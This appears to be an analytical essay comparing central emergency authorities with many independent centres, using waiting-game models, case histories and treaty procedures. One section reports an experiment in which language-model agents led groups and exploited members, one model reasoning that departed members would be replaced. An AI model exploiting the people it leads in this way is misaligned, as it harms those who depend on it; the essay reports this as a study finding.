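Real centres have different costs, and each can only guess at the others' costs. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) analysed this version of the waiting game in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. Centres no longer need to act at random, because each waits for a time that depends on its own cost. The waiting is wasteful, but it reveals something about each centre's cost and results in the centre with the lowest cost acting first.

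The average delay follows the same formula as before, with c replaced by the expected lowest cost among the centres. The table uses b = 1 and costs that average 10 in every column.

| Number of centres | Every cost is 10 | Costs spread evenly from 5 to 15 | Costs spread evenly from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 days | 4.2 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 8 days | 5.3 days | 2.7 days |
| 10 | 9 days | 5.3 days | 1.6 days |

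If costs vary widely, adding centres shortens the delay, even though each centre becomes more reluctant to act. In the last column, a centre with a cost of 10 is prepared to wait about 4 days if there is one other centre and about 35 days if there are nine. But the centre with the lowest cost of the ten probably has a cost below 2, and it acts long before then. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019), in *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, found the same two opposing effects in a more general model, where a larger group may act earlier or later than a smaller one, depending on how costs are distributed.

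Barbieri and colleagues also find that when several groups compete for a prize that goes to whichever acts first, more competition reduces delay. A private reward for acting also reduces delay because it lowers the net cost. If the centre that ends the hazard gets credit worth 4, its net cost falls from 10 to 6, and ten identical centres wait 5.4 days on average instead of 9. Critics who say that more centres always mean longer delays are therefore wrong, but their argument is stronger when the centres have similar costs, get little credit for acting and suffer only a small part of the harm.

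### Starting twice, or not at all

Centres that are eager to act can still lose time. One police chief may arrest a lookout whom another department is following to find the rest of the gang. Each action makes sense on its own, but together they leave the gang at large. Chiefs who know this may each wait to see what the neighbouring departments intend to do, so nobody acts.

Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, built the standard economic model of this problem. Two firms could each enter a market that has room for one, and each knows its own cost of entry but not the other's. Unlike the centres in the waiting game, each firm wants to be the one that enters, but it holds back because it would lose money if both did.

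Two laboratories that could each develop a test for a new disease face much the same choice. One test is enough, and it is worth 100 to the public. A laboratory earns 90 if it alone develops the test and nothing if both do. Its cost is either 20 or 60, with equal probability. The game then goes as follows:

- **Both laboratories have low costs.** Both start at once, and the second test is wasted.
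- **One has a low cost.** It starts at once while the other holds back, which is the best possible result.
- **Both have high costs.** Neither starts in the first round, because each fears that the other is cheap and has already begun. Each then learns from the silence that the other is also expensive, and starts with a probability of one in three in every following round. They start together in one case out of five, and on average they lose another 0.8 of a round before anyone starts.

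Changing the rewards can't remove both delay and duplication in the last case. A larger prize makes a laboratory start sooner but also makes duplication more likely. According to the formulas in a set of online notes on the paper, *Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010), cutting the additional wait from 0.8 to 0.4 of a round would raise the chance of duplication from 20 to 30 per cent.

Suppose a central authority knows nothing about either laboratory's costs and orders one, picked at random, to start at once. This avoids delay and duplication, but when one laboratory is cheap and the other expensive, the authority picks the expensive one half the time. The table compares the average net value to the public for three pairs of costs. In the urgent case, a test that starts after the first round is worthless, while in the other case it is worth as much as one that starts at once.

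| Each laboratory's possible costs | Authority picks at random | Laboratories decide, urgent | Laboratories decide, no urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or 45 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 or 60 | 60 | 55 | 62 |
| 10 or 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 |

The middle row shows why urgency favours a central choice, even one made with poorer information. The laboratories do slightly better on their own when time is unlimited, because they work out which of them is cheaper, but they do worse under time pressure, because neither starts in time if both are expensive.

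The general condition for the urgent case is short. Let V be the value of the test, L and H the low and high costs, and q the probability that a laboratory's cost is low. A random central choice is better if

q²L + (1 − q)²(V − H) > q(1 − q)(H − L)

The left side is the loss when the laboratories decide for themselves. Its first term is the duplicated cost when both laboratories are cheap, and its second is the value of the test they fail to develop when both are expensive. The right side is the loss when the authority orders an expensive laboratory to do what a cheap one could have done. In the middle row, the loss is 15 when the laboratories decide and 10 when the authority does, so the authority does better.

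In the bottom row, by contrast, the laboratories should decide for themselves even in an emergency. Their possible costs are so far apart that picking the wrong laboratory would be too expensive a mistake for an authority that doesn't know them. Bolton and Farrell conclude that decentralisation is desirable when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, and strictly undesirable when the problem is urgent and private information matters less. Advocates of centralisation who quote only the part about urgency leave out the condition about private information.

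Bolton and Farrell also found that the coordination problems disappear as the number of firms becomes very large, provided everyone knows how costs are distributed. In a large market, each firm can predict what share of the others will enter, even if it knows nothing about any particular one. This helps defenders of polycentric governance only a little, because a few dozen governments or a handful of AI developers are far from that limit. The result also concerns markets that can hold many firms, whereas a hazard may need exactly one centre to act.

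### What a central emergency authority is for

These causes of delay are the basis of the case for a central emergency authority, a body that can order all the others to act during an emergency. Because every centre must report to it, it can recognise a pattern that no single centre would notice. It names the centre that has to act, so no centre can wait for another to do so. If a measure needs several centres, it gives them compatible instructions and orders them to start at the same time. In the waiting game with ten identical centres, the centres lose a total of 100 before and during the response. An authority that ordered one of them to act immediately would reduce the total to 10, and the others could share that loss.

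Some emergency measures work only if enough centres take part. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups that need a minimum number of participants to succeed, and in which only each member knows how burdensome taking part would be for them. Members have a reason to wait to see who else commits. An order removes that reason if the centres believe the authority will enforce it on everyone.

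*Multiregulation and Development* (2013) supports central control of some matters because of the quality of decisions, not their speed. It concludes that centralisation suits matters that can threaten society, such as public health and security, while decentralisation suits projects with great potential value and little downside. This fits the centralisers' view that one system can suit ordinary policy and another can suit emergencies.

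However, the authority has to step in early to shorten the average delay. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, examined a waiting game between two players with a time limit, after which one of them is chosen at random to do the job. In the example with c = 10 and b = 1, a centre that waits for the random choice has an even chance of avoiding the cost. That chance is worth 5, or five days of losses, so neither centre volunteers in the last five days before the deadline. If the authority appoints someone on day 3, both centres wait until then. If it appoints someone on day 20, they may volunteer during the first 15 days and then stop, and the average delay is still 5 days. A deadline on day 5 or later rules out the longest waits but does not shorten the average.

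A deadline can also discourage centres from finding out how much action would cost them. Morath showed that a player may gain by visibly remaining ignorant of its own cost, because a rival then knows that the player will wait until the deadline, and a rival with a low cost prefers to act immediately. An authority that wants good information may therefore have to demand it before the emergency, when centres have less to gain from ignorance.

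American war production is a well-known example of the centralisers' argument. In the standard account, which *The Paradox of Planning* describes and disputes, mobilisation for the Second World War began badly because the War Production Board lacked authority and used poor methods, then succeeded because the Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, a form of central planning. The paper argues that the plan was too limited and came too late to explain the recovery, and that munitions may have been slow to arrive because production takes time to build up. If that is right, much of the delay was in execution, and giving the Board more power at the start would have saved less time than the standard account suggests.

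### When the authority chooses wrongly

In Bolton and Farrell's model, the central authority acts at once but knows less than the centres do. Real central bodies also have delays, which the model leaves out, but even a body without delays would be weakened by its lack of local knowledge. A ministry in the capital may not know which hospital has spare beds or which engineer understands the failing system. The centres do know, and under private information the waiting game uses that knowledge by leaving the job to the centre that can do it at the lowest cost.

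How much this matters depends on how widely costs differ. In the waiting game with ten centres and costs spread from 0 to 20, a random choice costs 10 on average, against less than 2 for the cheapest centre. But the centres lose about 16 between them while they wait for the cheapest to come forward, so their total loss is about 18. The ignorant authority still does better, as it does in every case in the table of waiting times, because the centres lose more by waiting than they gain from finding the best candidate. The authority does worse in the bottom row of the laboratory table, where the expensive laboratory costs seven times as much as the cheap one.

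These calculations assume that a badly chosen centre still does the job, but at a higher cost. In an emergency, the authority may choose a centre that can't do the job at all, and then it has to notice the failure and choose again. If noticing takes ten days, one mistake loses more time than ten identical centres would have lost by waiting, which is nine days on average. A central order can also repeat the same mistake everywhere. A review of Alexander Field's book about the American war economy, published on the economics website Econlib, describes planning decisions that "defied all reason", such as those behind the severe shortage of landing craft. The review uses the book to argue against central planning, so it collects errors and can't show how often planners got things right.

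Centralisers can reply that an authority should ask the centres for information before choosing one to do the job. That would help with facts that a centre has no reason to hide, such as the number of cases in its hospitals. Costs are harder to learn this way, because a centre that expects the job to go to whoever reports the lowest cost has a reason to exaggerate its own. The authority can weaken that reason by promising to pay the chosen centre's costs, but a centre may then exaggerate to be paid more, and checking its figures takes time.

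## The argument for many centres and the delays of central emergency action

An authority that acts immediately would often do better than centres that wait for one another, but defenders of polycentric governance doubt that real authorities act that fast. They also object that the waiting game gives centres only two choices, to volunteer or to hold back. A real centre can also try something new, copy a neighbour or correct its own mistake while officials elsewhere are still deciding what to do.

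### What independent centres can do

When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, the masters of many nearby ships began a rescue on their own initiative. The master of the largest vessel coordinated the work at sea and defied the government's attempts to take over. Politicians and senior officials hastily set up a policy centre, but it had little to do except follow events, deal with the press and control the crowd of volunteers. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin (1993) recount the rescue in *Crisis Decision Making*, an article on centralisation in emergencies that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*.

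The rescue shows the simplest advantage of having many centres, which is that a willing centre can act without anyone else's consent. Suppose any one of five centres could stop a hazard, and each takes between 0 and 20 days to decide, with every length equally likely. A single centre takes 10 days on average, but the quickest of the five takes just over 3. This advantage shrinks if the centres wait for one another or for the same laboratory result. If all five must act to stop the hazard, the response depends on the slowest, which takes nearly 17 days on average.

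Centres can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, argued that a choice between "the market" and "the state" leaves out much of how people govern shared resources. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), introducing a volume of essays in her tradition, judges institutions partly by whether they help people innovate, learn and adapt. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* extends her argument to climate policy and lists six advantages that many centres have over central direction by national governments: competition, cooperation, legitimacy that makes people willing to help, learning through experiments, resilience, and good results that nobody planned.

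The value of experiments depends on how long they take. If an untested measure has a 30 per cent chance of working and a trial lasts two weeks, five centres that try different measures have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one that works within that time. An authority that imposed one measure at a time on everybody would need ten weeks for the same chance. It could order five regions to try different measures, but its officials would have to defend a plan in which most trials would probably fail. Either way, two weeks is a long time if harm doubles every two days. Experiments therefore suit climate policy, or preparations for the next emergency, better than the first days of a fast one.

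Another advantage of having many centres is that the others need not repeat one centre's error. If each of five centres independently has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a harmful policy, all five will do so in only one case out of 100,000. A single authority with the same chance of error would impose a harmful policy on all five in one case out of ten. However, the average number of centres with a harmful policy is the same in both arrangements, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the independent centres errs. Separate decisions help most when the centres that chose well can help the others recover, and least when one centre's mistake harms everybody.

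Defenders also point to the value of local knowledge. In *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* (2011), Michael McGinnis argues that institutions built from the bottom up should fit local circumstances better, because people who know those circumstances chose them. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, NASA's managers on the ground wanted to continue towards a lunar landing. The astronauts had felt the jolt and better understood how serious the damage was. As 't Hart and colleagues describe it, ground control gradually gave up part of its authority, and the two groups worked out the return to Earth together. The case supports sharing decisions with those closest to the danger, though the astronauts could not have managed without help from the ground.

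### How reports reach the top

*Frontline Crisis Response* (2023) gives the usual defence of top-down command, which is that clear lines of authority allow quick decisions and coordinated action. Critics of top-down command reply that leaders at the top do not know enough about what is happening. 't Hart and colleagues accept that power often moves upward in an emergency, whether to a small group of leaders, from local to national government, or to an executive with exceptional powers, but they argue that this is only one of several patterns. Their evidence is a set of cases chosen to illustrate each pattern, so it shows how central action can fail but not how often it does.

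A report takes time to move up a hierarchy. If it passes through four levels and each holds it for half a day, it reaches the top after two days. It may also stop on the way. If each level passes on a genuine warning 90 per cent of the time, only 66 per cent of them get through all four. Officials have reasons to hold back early reports, which are often sketchy and contradictory and circulate alongside rumours. Checking a report prevents mistakes but lengthens the delay.

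The Heysel Stadium disaster in Brussels in 1985 shows how a chain of command can stop a warning altogether. Fighting broke out between football supporters before the European Cup final, and the panic that followed killed 39 people and injured 450. During the critical 25 minutes, several constables and junior officers of the Belgian national police saw that the situation was becoming serious. Their instructions barely covered such an event, they could not reach their section commander, and the rules barred them from contacting anyone more senior. The disaster also had earlier causes, including poor preparation by the authorities and the football unions.

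Dutch police commanders in the early 1980s avoided a similar delay by ignoring the official procedure for requesting reinforcements. The country had 148 local police forces and one national force. A town that needed help against rioters had to send its request through the mayor to the provincial governor, who decided after consulting the Home Office. This took too long, so commanders called for help through their own channels and obtained permission afterwards. Although the formal procedure was centralised, the quick response depended on commanders who could act without it.

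Reports to a central authority can be inaccurate as well as slow. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* describes a model of a company whose divisions must coordinate. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to each division's particular circumstances, so managers exaggerate them to influence its decisions. Managers report to one another almost as honestly as to headquarters, because they also want to coordinate. In the model, decentralisation therefore works better even in some cases where coordination is vital. Centralisation works better if the divisions are very different or their managers are strongly biased towards their own division. Governments and competing AI companies often fit that description, so defenders of polycentric governance need to show that these actors' interests are close enough before using the model to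 argue for decentralisation.

### How much evidence an official wants

An official who receives a worrying report has to judge whether it justifies action. Suppose that acting costs C and, if the hazard is real, averts a loss of L. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, acting is worthwhile when

p > C/L

With L = 20 and C = 1, the threshold is 5 per cent. Twenty precautions taken at that probability would cost 20 in total and avert one loss of 20 on average, so they would break even. But an official may also fear ridicule or a ruined career after a false alarm, which the public would not suffer. If that fear leads the official to treat C as 6 instead of 1, the official's threshold rises to 30 per cent.

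The effect on timing depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. Suppose the hazard starts with a 1 per cent probability of being real (odds of 1 to 99), and new evidence doubles the odds every two days.

| Day | Probability that the hazard is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 12 | 39% |

The odds must rise about 5-fold for the probability to reach 5 per cent, which takes just under 5 days, and about 42-fold for it to reach 30 per cent, which takes just under 11 days. The second official therefore acts about six days later than the first on the same evidence. If the harm is also doubling every two days, it grows another 8-fold in those six days.

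The calculation treats the official's fear as a cost of every action. If the extra 5 applies only to false alarms, the threshold is 24 per cent instead of 30, and the delay is about five days instead of six. Fear of blame for doing nothing lowers the threshold. An official who feels a cost of 6 would return to a threshold of 5 per cent if a missed hazard felt like a loss of 120 instead of 20.

In the cases that 't Hart and colleagues collected, blame both discouraged leaders from taking charge and encouraged them to do so. Some leaders who doubted they could succeed insisted that the crisis was another agency's responsibility. At Heysel, by contrast, the Belgian interior minister deliberately let officials at the stadium decide whether the match should go ahead, and promised to take responsibility for their choice. The press and parliament condemned him as indifferent. Such reactions encourage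 leaders to intervene visibly, even when people on the spot are better placed to decide.

Legal thresholds can add to the delay. When the article appeared in 1993, the US president had to declare a disaster before the Federal Emergency Management Agency began coordinating the response. 't Hart and colleagues note that central governments may be very reluctant to take responsibility for an event that does not seem to fit the legal definition of a disaster, even if its effects are clearly national.

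Officials in independent centres also delay because they fear false alarms, but one cautious official cannot hold up all the centres. Suppose five officials see the same evidence but differ in how much they fear a false alarm, rated 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If any of them may act, the first does so just before day 5. If only one of them, picked at random, may act, action comes on about day 9 on average. Letting any official act also produces more false alarms, because the least cautious one always decides.

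### One desk, and the people who carry out its orders

Decisions can also queue. Requests to a crisis office may arrive at random, and some take longer to settle than others. If the office can settle an average of ten a day, then in the standard queueing model the average number of days from request to decision is one divided by the spare capacity, which is ten minus the average number of requests that arrive each day.

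| Requests per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 hours |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | grows for as long as the surge lasts |

An office that copes in normal times can therefore fail suddenly in an emergency, when requests multiply. If five centres with similar offices divided nine requests a day equally, they would decide each one in about 3 hours. A larger central staff would also help, but only if its members could decide matters themselves, because extra staff don't shorten the queue for a minister's signature.

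The Dutch government experienced such an overload in December 1975. South Moluccan militants had held a train at Wijster for two days and had killed two hostages when sympathisers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Official plans required the judicial authorities to lead a national response to terrorism, but the ministerial crisis centre was under enormous pressure, and the mayor of Amsterdam, a former justice minister, received a prominent role in managing the consulate siege. Boin, 't Hart and colleagues recall in *Decision Making and Coordinating* (2016) that President Barack Obama held five national security meetings in March 2011 about plans for a single military operation. A president cannot give that much attention to every decision when several urgent ones arrive together.

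When emergency decisions go through one office, the response also depends heavily on the person in charge. During unrest in Amsterdam in June 1966, Mayor Van Hall received notes that an angry crowd was turning on a newspaper, followed by increasingly urgent calls for help from its editor. He did not act or tell the advisers in the room. By the time somebody else intervened, the worst danger had passed because the construction workers in the crowd had gone for lunch.

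After the centre has decided, local organisations still have to carry out the order. 't Hart and colleagues report that competition between the US armed services damaged planning for the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and that national rescue teams clashed over search procedures after the San Salvador earthquake. Agencies compete in a crisis partly because a poor performance can threaten their budgets or existence. A crisis centre may then be little more than a place where agencies bargain, and their field staff may not follow the agreements made there. In such cases a formally central system still has much of the bargaining that critics attribute to polycentric governance.

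The paper offers two hypotheses for later research to test. The first is that agencies put their rivalries aside when they have only minutes or hours, and resume them when the pressure eases. If so, central coordination works better in the first hours of an emergency than in the following weeks. The second is that extreme time pressure makes leaders of rigid hierarchies centralise further, while staff in the field become paralysed, in which case a rigid hierarchy may waste those first hours.

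Local improvisation is not reliably better than central direction. Operators improvised at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Bhopal chemical plant without preventing either accident, and American police officers who acted without effective control during riots in the 1960s sometimes used excessive force. Defenders of many centres can fairly argue that central orders are slower than they look on an organisation chart, but they need further evidence that the people who act first will act well.

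### Creating a central institution and changing it

If no central authority exists, governments have to create one. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international institutions to judge whether AI needs a central body. They found arguments on both sides. One argument against a central body was that such institutions take a long time to set up.

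| Agreement | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff talks of 1947 | 19 countries | 8 months | Tariffs cut by 26% |
| Uruguay Round of trade talks, begun in 1986 | 125 parties | 91 months | Tariffs cut by 38% |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | Not given | 3 years of talks, then 8 years before it took effect | Treaty in force |

The Kyoto Protocol was adopted in December 1997 and took a little over seven years to come into force. The Uruguay Round of trade talks lasted more than eleven times as long as the 1947 talks and had between six and seven times as many participants. It also covered subjects beyond tariffs, such as services and intellectual property, so the number of participants explains only part of the difference in length.

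These figures measure how long governments took to create or extend a set of rules, not how quickly an existing authority would respond to an emergency. They show how slow joint decisions can be, and they are evidence against waiting for a fast hazard to appear before negotiating a central authority.

Cihon and colleagues expected talks over a central AI institution to be especially long because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. They also worried that practices would change during the negotiations, allowing some actors to effectively set the rules through their own conduct.

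Their other concern was that central institutions can be brittle. An institution built to be stable may not adapt to a problem its founders did not foresee. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic, though they add that having many separate bodies can also favour powerful participants, because only they can afford to send people to all of them. A central institution may discredit later, better proposals if it fails publicly, or block them if it survives without being effective.

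Brittleness depends a good deal on design. Governments can require an institution to renegotiate its rules periodically, or let its powers expire unless they renew them. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could be better or worse than the existing patchwork, depending on how well it is designed.

### Leaders who can afford to lose a member

Even a quick authority may use its powers for its own benefit. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) models why this becomes more likely as a group grows. The members of a group share the fixed cost of running it, and one member, the leader, decides for all of them. Members are free to leave only every L rounds, and the leader can exploit another member by taking an amount d in each round until the next chance to leave. The exploited member then notices and leaves with probability α, and the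 model assumes that nobody takes that member's place.

The leader's only punishment is having to pay a larger share of the group's cost. If that cost is 1 per round and somebody leaves a group of 3, the leader's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, an increase of 1/6. In a group of 30 the same departure raises it by only 1/870. A larger group is cheaper for its members, but each of them matters less to the leader. In a group of m members, the leader has no reason to exploit anyone if

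αδᴸ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δᴸ)

where δ is the probability that the game continues after each round. The left side measures the expected punishment, which begins only after L rounds, and the right side measures the gain before then. A longer lock-in postpones the punishment and gives the leader more time to exploit the member, so it makes the condition harder to meet.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran their simulations with a lock-in of 5 rounds, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and α = 1. With these values, a group needs at least 3 members to be worth joining and can have at most 7 if the threat of leaving is to restrain its leader. Thirty people who all want to belong to such groups therefore need at least five groups. Changing only the lock-in gives the following limits.

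| Rounds before members can leave | Largest group whose leader is accountable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 |

If members have to wait 50 rounds before they can leave, no group is both large enough to be worth joining and small enough to keep its leader accountable. A low chance of detection has a similar effect. If only half of exploited members notice and leave, the limit on group size with a 5-round lock-in falls from 7 to 5.

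Thirty agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna then played the game. They began under one leader in five runs and independently in another five. Two or more groups of 3 to 7 members existed side by side at some point in every run, and in 117 of the 200 periods overall. But the groups did not last. They grew beyond 7 members, their leaders exploited members, those members left, and new groups formed. When the agents began independently, leaders captured nearly all the gains from cooperation. When the agents began under one leader, leaders took slightly more than the entire gain, so the other members were collectively worse off than if each had stayed alone.

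Exit restrained leaders less than the formula predicts because leaders could replace the members who left. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, was shown the same situations and chose to begin new exploitation in 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. In the cases where only Sol did so, the main reason it gave was usually that new or returning members would soon fill the gaps. The experiment covered only two models and five random starting points, and actions within a run affected one another, so the percentages may not hold beyond these games.

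The model bears on the proposal for a central emergency authority, although it does not include emergencies or response times. Such an authority would cover every centre, and none could leave until the emergency ended, so α would be zero and the threat of exit would not restrain it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that auditing, reputation or legal sanctions can keep the leaders of larger groups accountable. A central authority would need such protections.

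### Emergency powers after the emergency

Many of these protections weaken in a crisis. 't Hart and colleagues observe that direct parliamentary scrutiny tends to decrease as a crisis intensifies, because people expect representatives to support the executive and accept more secrecy. This deference has a purpose, since constant challenges from parliament and the courts can distract an executive and leave it unable to act. But it also protects a leader who exaggerates a threat to gain power, and 't Hart and colleagues include crises that leaders deliberately bring about among the occasions for crisis government.

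Emergency powers can also outlast the danger that justified them. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Protracted violence, as in Northern Ireland, tends to lead to centralised emergency rule that lasts as long as the conflict. A Dutch study that 't Hart and colleagues cite found that central interference can upset relations between levels of government long after even a short crisis.

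The joint-decision trap helps to explain why emergency powers persist, because a leader who can veto the end of such a power has a reason to keep it. If the power has an expiry date, the leader must instead get agreement to extend it. The risk of abuse may also slow the response to an emergency. A centre that expects to lose its independence if it reports a hazard has a reason to delay the report, so an authority with strong and lasting powers could decide quickly but learn of hazards later.

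### Problems that many centres cause for themselves

Scholars sympathetic to polycentric governance have criticised it too. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis identifies six "traps" that real systems tend to fall into: structural inequities, a bias towards incremental change, great complexity, structural fissures, coordination failures and a lack of clarity about values. These can aggravate one another. For example, complexity gives the richest centres more power if only they can follow how the system works. The bias towards incremental change is particularly serious for fast hazards, because centres that adjust their rules a little at a time may never catch up with a danger that doubles every few days.

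The treaties on the ozone layer and the climate show how centres can work against each other while each does its own job. Cihon and colleagues recount that, from 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-destroying chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons do not damage the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases. Governments resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment, agreed almost three decades later, which itself takes effect over a long period. No central body had the authority to resolve it sooner.

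McGinnis argues that even imperfect polycentric systems give people several ways to correct failures, which he sees as a reason for hope but not a guarantee. Whether people use them is an empirical question. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023), by Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and colleagues, identifies a gap in research on how such systems change over time. It proposes tracing how a system's context and operations produce outcomes, and how those outcomes feed back into the system. Without such studies, a researcher who observes a failure cannot tell whether the centres are about to correct it or it will make another more likely.

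Existing theory also does not establish how many centres a given problem needs. According to a commentary from UC Davis, Ostrom did not regard polycentric governance as a panacea, but neither she nor later writers explained how much of it, or what type, is useful in different circumstances. Defenders often expect the centres to find a suitable arrangement by adjusting to one another. Trade policy offers some support for this, because many regional, bilateral and sectoral agreements eventually grew together into the World Trade Organization, although the process took decades, according to Cihon and colleagues.

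## The argument for many centres with emergency powers agreed in advance

Under an intermediate position, many centres would keep making ordinary policy, where experiments and local knowledge help most. Before any emergency, they would agree on who may act, what conditions must be met, how long the powers last and who reviews their use. They would then not have to bargain over these powers while the harm grows.

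The law of the sea offers an example. In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England, outside British waters. Ten days later, after salvage had failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil, although the government had no clear legal right to destroy a foreign ship there. A 1969 convention created that right. According to IMO's *Conventions*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations agency for shipping), a state may act against another country's ship on the high seas after an accident if there is a grave risk of oil pollution. The threatened state must normally consult the country where the ship is registered, except in extreme urgency. Its measures must be proportionate and end once they have served their purpose. The state owes compensation for excessive damage, and either side can take a dispute to conciliation and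 then arbitration. The convention therefore settles all four matters without creating a central emergency authority.

### Tightening a treaty without unanimity

Some hazards call for a stricter common rule, which brings back the problem of unanimity. States have found ways round it by consenting once, in advance, to a procedure instead of to each result. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls:

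1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If every effort at consensus fails, they vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The United Nations notifies every party, and the new limit binds all of them six months later unless the decision sets another date. It binds those that voted against it too.

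If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, the proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from the developing countries and 26 from the others. It therefore takes at least 25 of the richer countries to block it without support from developing countries, and no country can do so alone. The original treaty instead required the votes of countries that together consumed at least half of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest consumers. The 1990 London Amendment, published by UNEP, replaced that requirement with a majority in each group.

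For the five centres in the earlier example, a two-thirds rule means four votes. If the existing rule is 3, Centres 4, 6, 8 and 10 could raise it to nearly 5 over Centre 2's objection. If the rule is already 5, Centres 2 and 4 can together block an increase. The procedure thus prevents one outlier from blocking a change but still allows a sizeable minority to do so. Centres that want stricter rules can also adopt them on their own, because Article 2(11) allows any party to go further than the treaty requires.

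The parties have adjusted the protocol at seven meetings, each time by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably still affects the talks, since a country that expects to be outvoted gains little by holding out.

Adjustments are quick by treaty standards. The parties agreed the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991. Those agreed on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Both sets took effect about eight months after they were agreed. With the six months' notice beforehand, the process takes about 14 months. A harm that doubles every 60 days would grow more than 130-fold in that time.

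The procedure also covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1997 the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. The United Nations (1997) announced that the adjustments would take effect six months after its notice. The amendment needed ratifications and did not take effect until November 1999. The faster procedure is therefore least likely to be available when a hazard is new.

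### Treating silence as consent

Governments can hold up a rule by neglecting it as well as by opposing it. Under the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. IMO reports that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. The 1974 version reversed the default for most of its technical rules, a device known as tacit acceptance:

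1. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, expanded to include all member governments of the convention, adopts an amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting.
2. Governments then have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting choose it.
3. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
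4. Otherwise it counts as accepted and takes effect six months later, except for governments that objected.

Suppose 60 of 100 governments accept an amendment, 5 object and 35 never reply. The amendment fails under the old rule, because 60 is less than two-thirds, but passes easily under tacit acceptance. Tacit acceptance overcomes inertia but does little against determined opposition, because a little over a third of the governments can still defeat the amendment and any objector can stay out of it.

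IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. That is much better than amendments never taking effect, but it is too slow for an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance for a new code on the security of ships and ports. They adopted it in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

The period for objections can be far shorter when governments have already given a body the power to act. The European Union's Single Resolution Board deals with failing banks in the euro area. Under the 2014 regulation that created it, the Board's plan for a bank can take effect unless the European Commission or the Council of ministers objects within 24 hours. In June 2017 the Board used this procedure to sell Spain's Banco Popular overnight.

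| Procedure | What stops a measure | Does it bind objectors? | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | At least half of either country group, or more than a third of all votes | Yes | About 8 months |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | More than a third of governments, or half of world tonnage | No | 18 to 24 months |
| EU plan for a failing bank | An objection from the Commission or the Council | Yes | About a day |

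### A lead agency or a network

The Single Resolution Board is a lead agency, a single body that collects information and directs the response. The alternative is a network, in which national agencies share information and coordinate as equals. *Building European Union capacity to manage transboundary crises* (Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer, 2014) compares the two models on sense-making (working out what is happening), coordination and legitimacy in crises that cross both borders and policy areas.

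A lead agency needs fewer lines of communication for sense-making than a network does. If 27 national agencies each report to one body, they need 27 lines, but if each talks to every other, they need 351. The network, however, still works if one member fails or misreads the evidence. In coordinating the response, a lead agency can decide who does what, provided it has the authority and the national agencies comply, while a network has to persuade its members.

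A lead agency has a harder time gaining legitimacy. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Transboundary crisis management in the European Union* calls banking a textbook case, because a board in Brussels manages the crisis while voters still hold national leaders responsible for the outcome. A leader who expects blame for someone else's decision has a reason to resist it, which could slow its execution.

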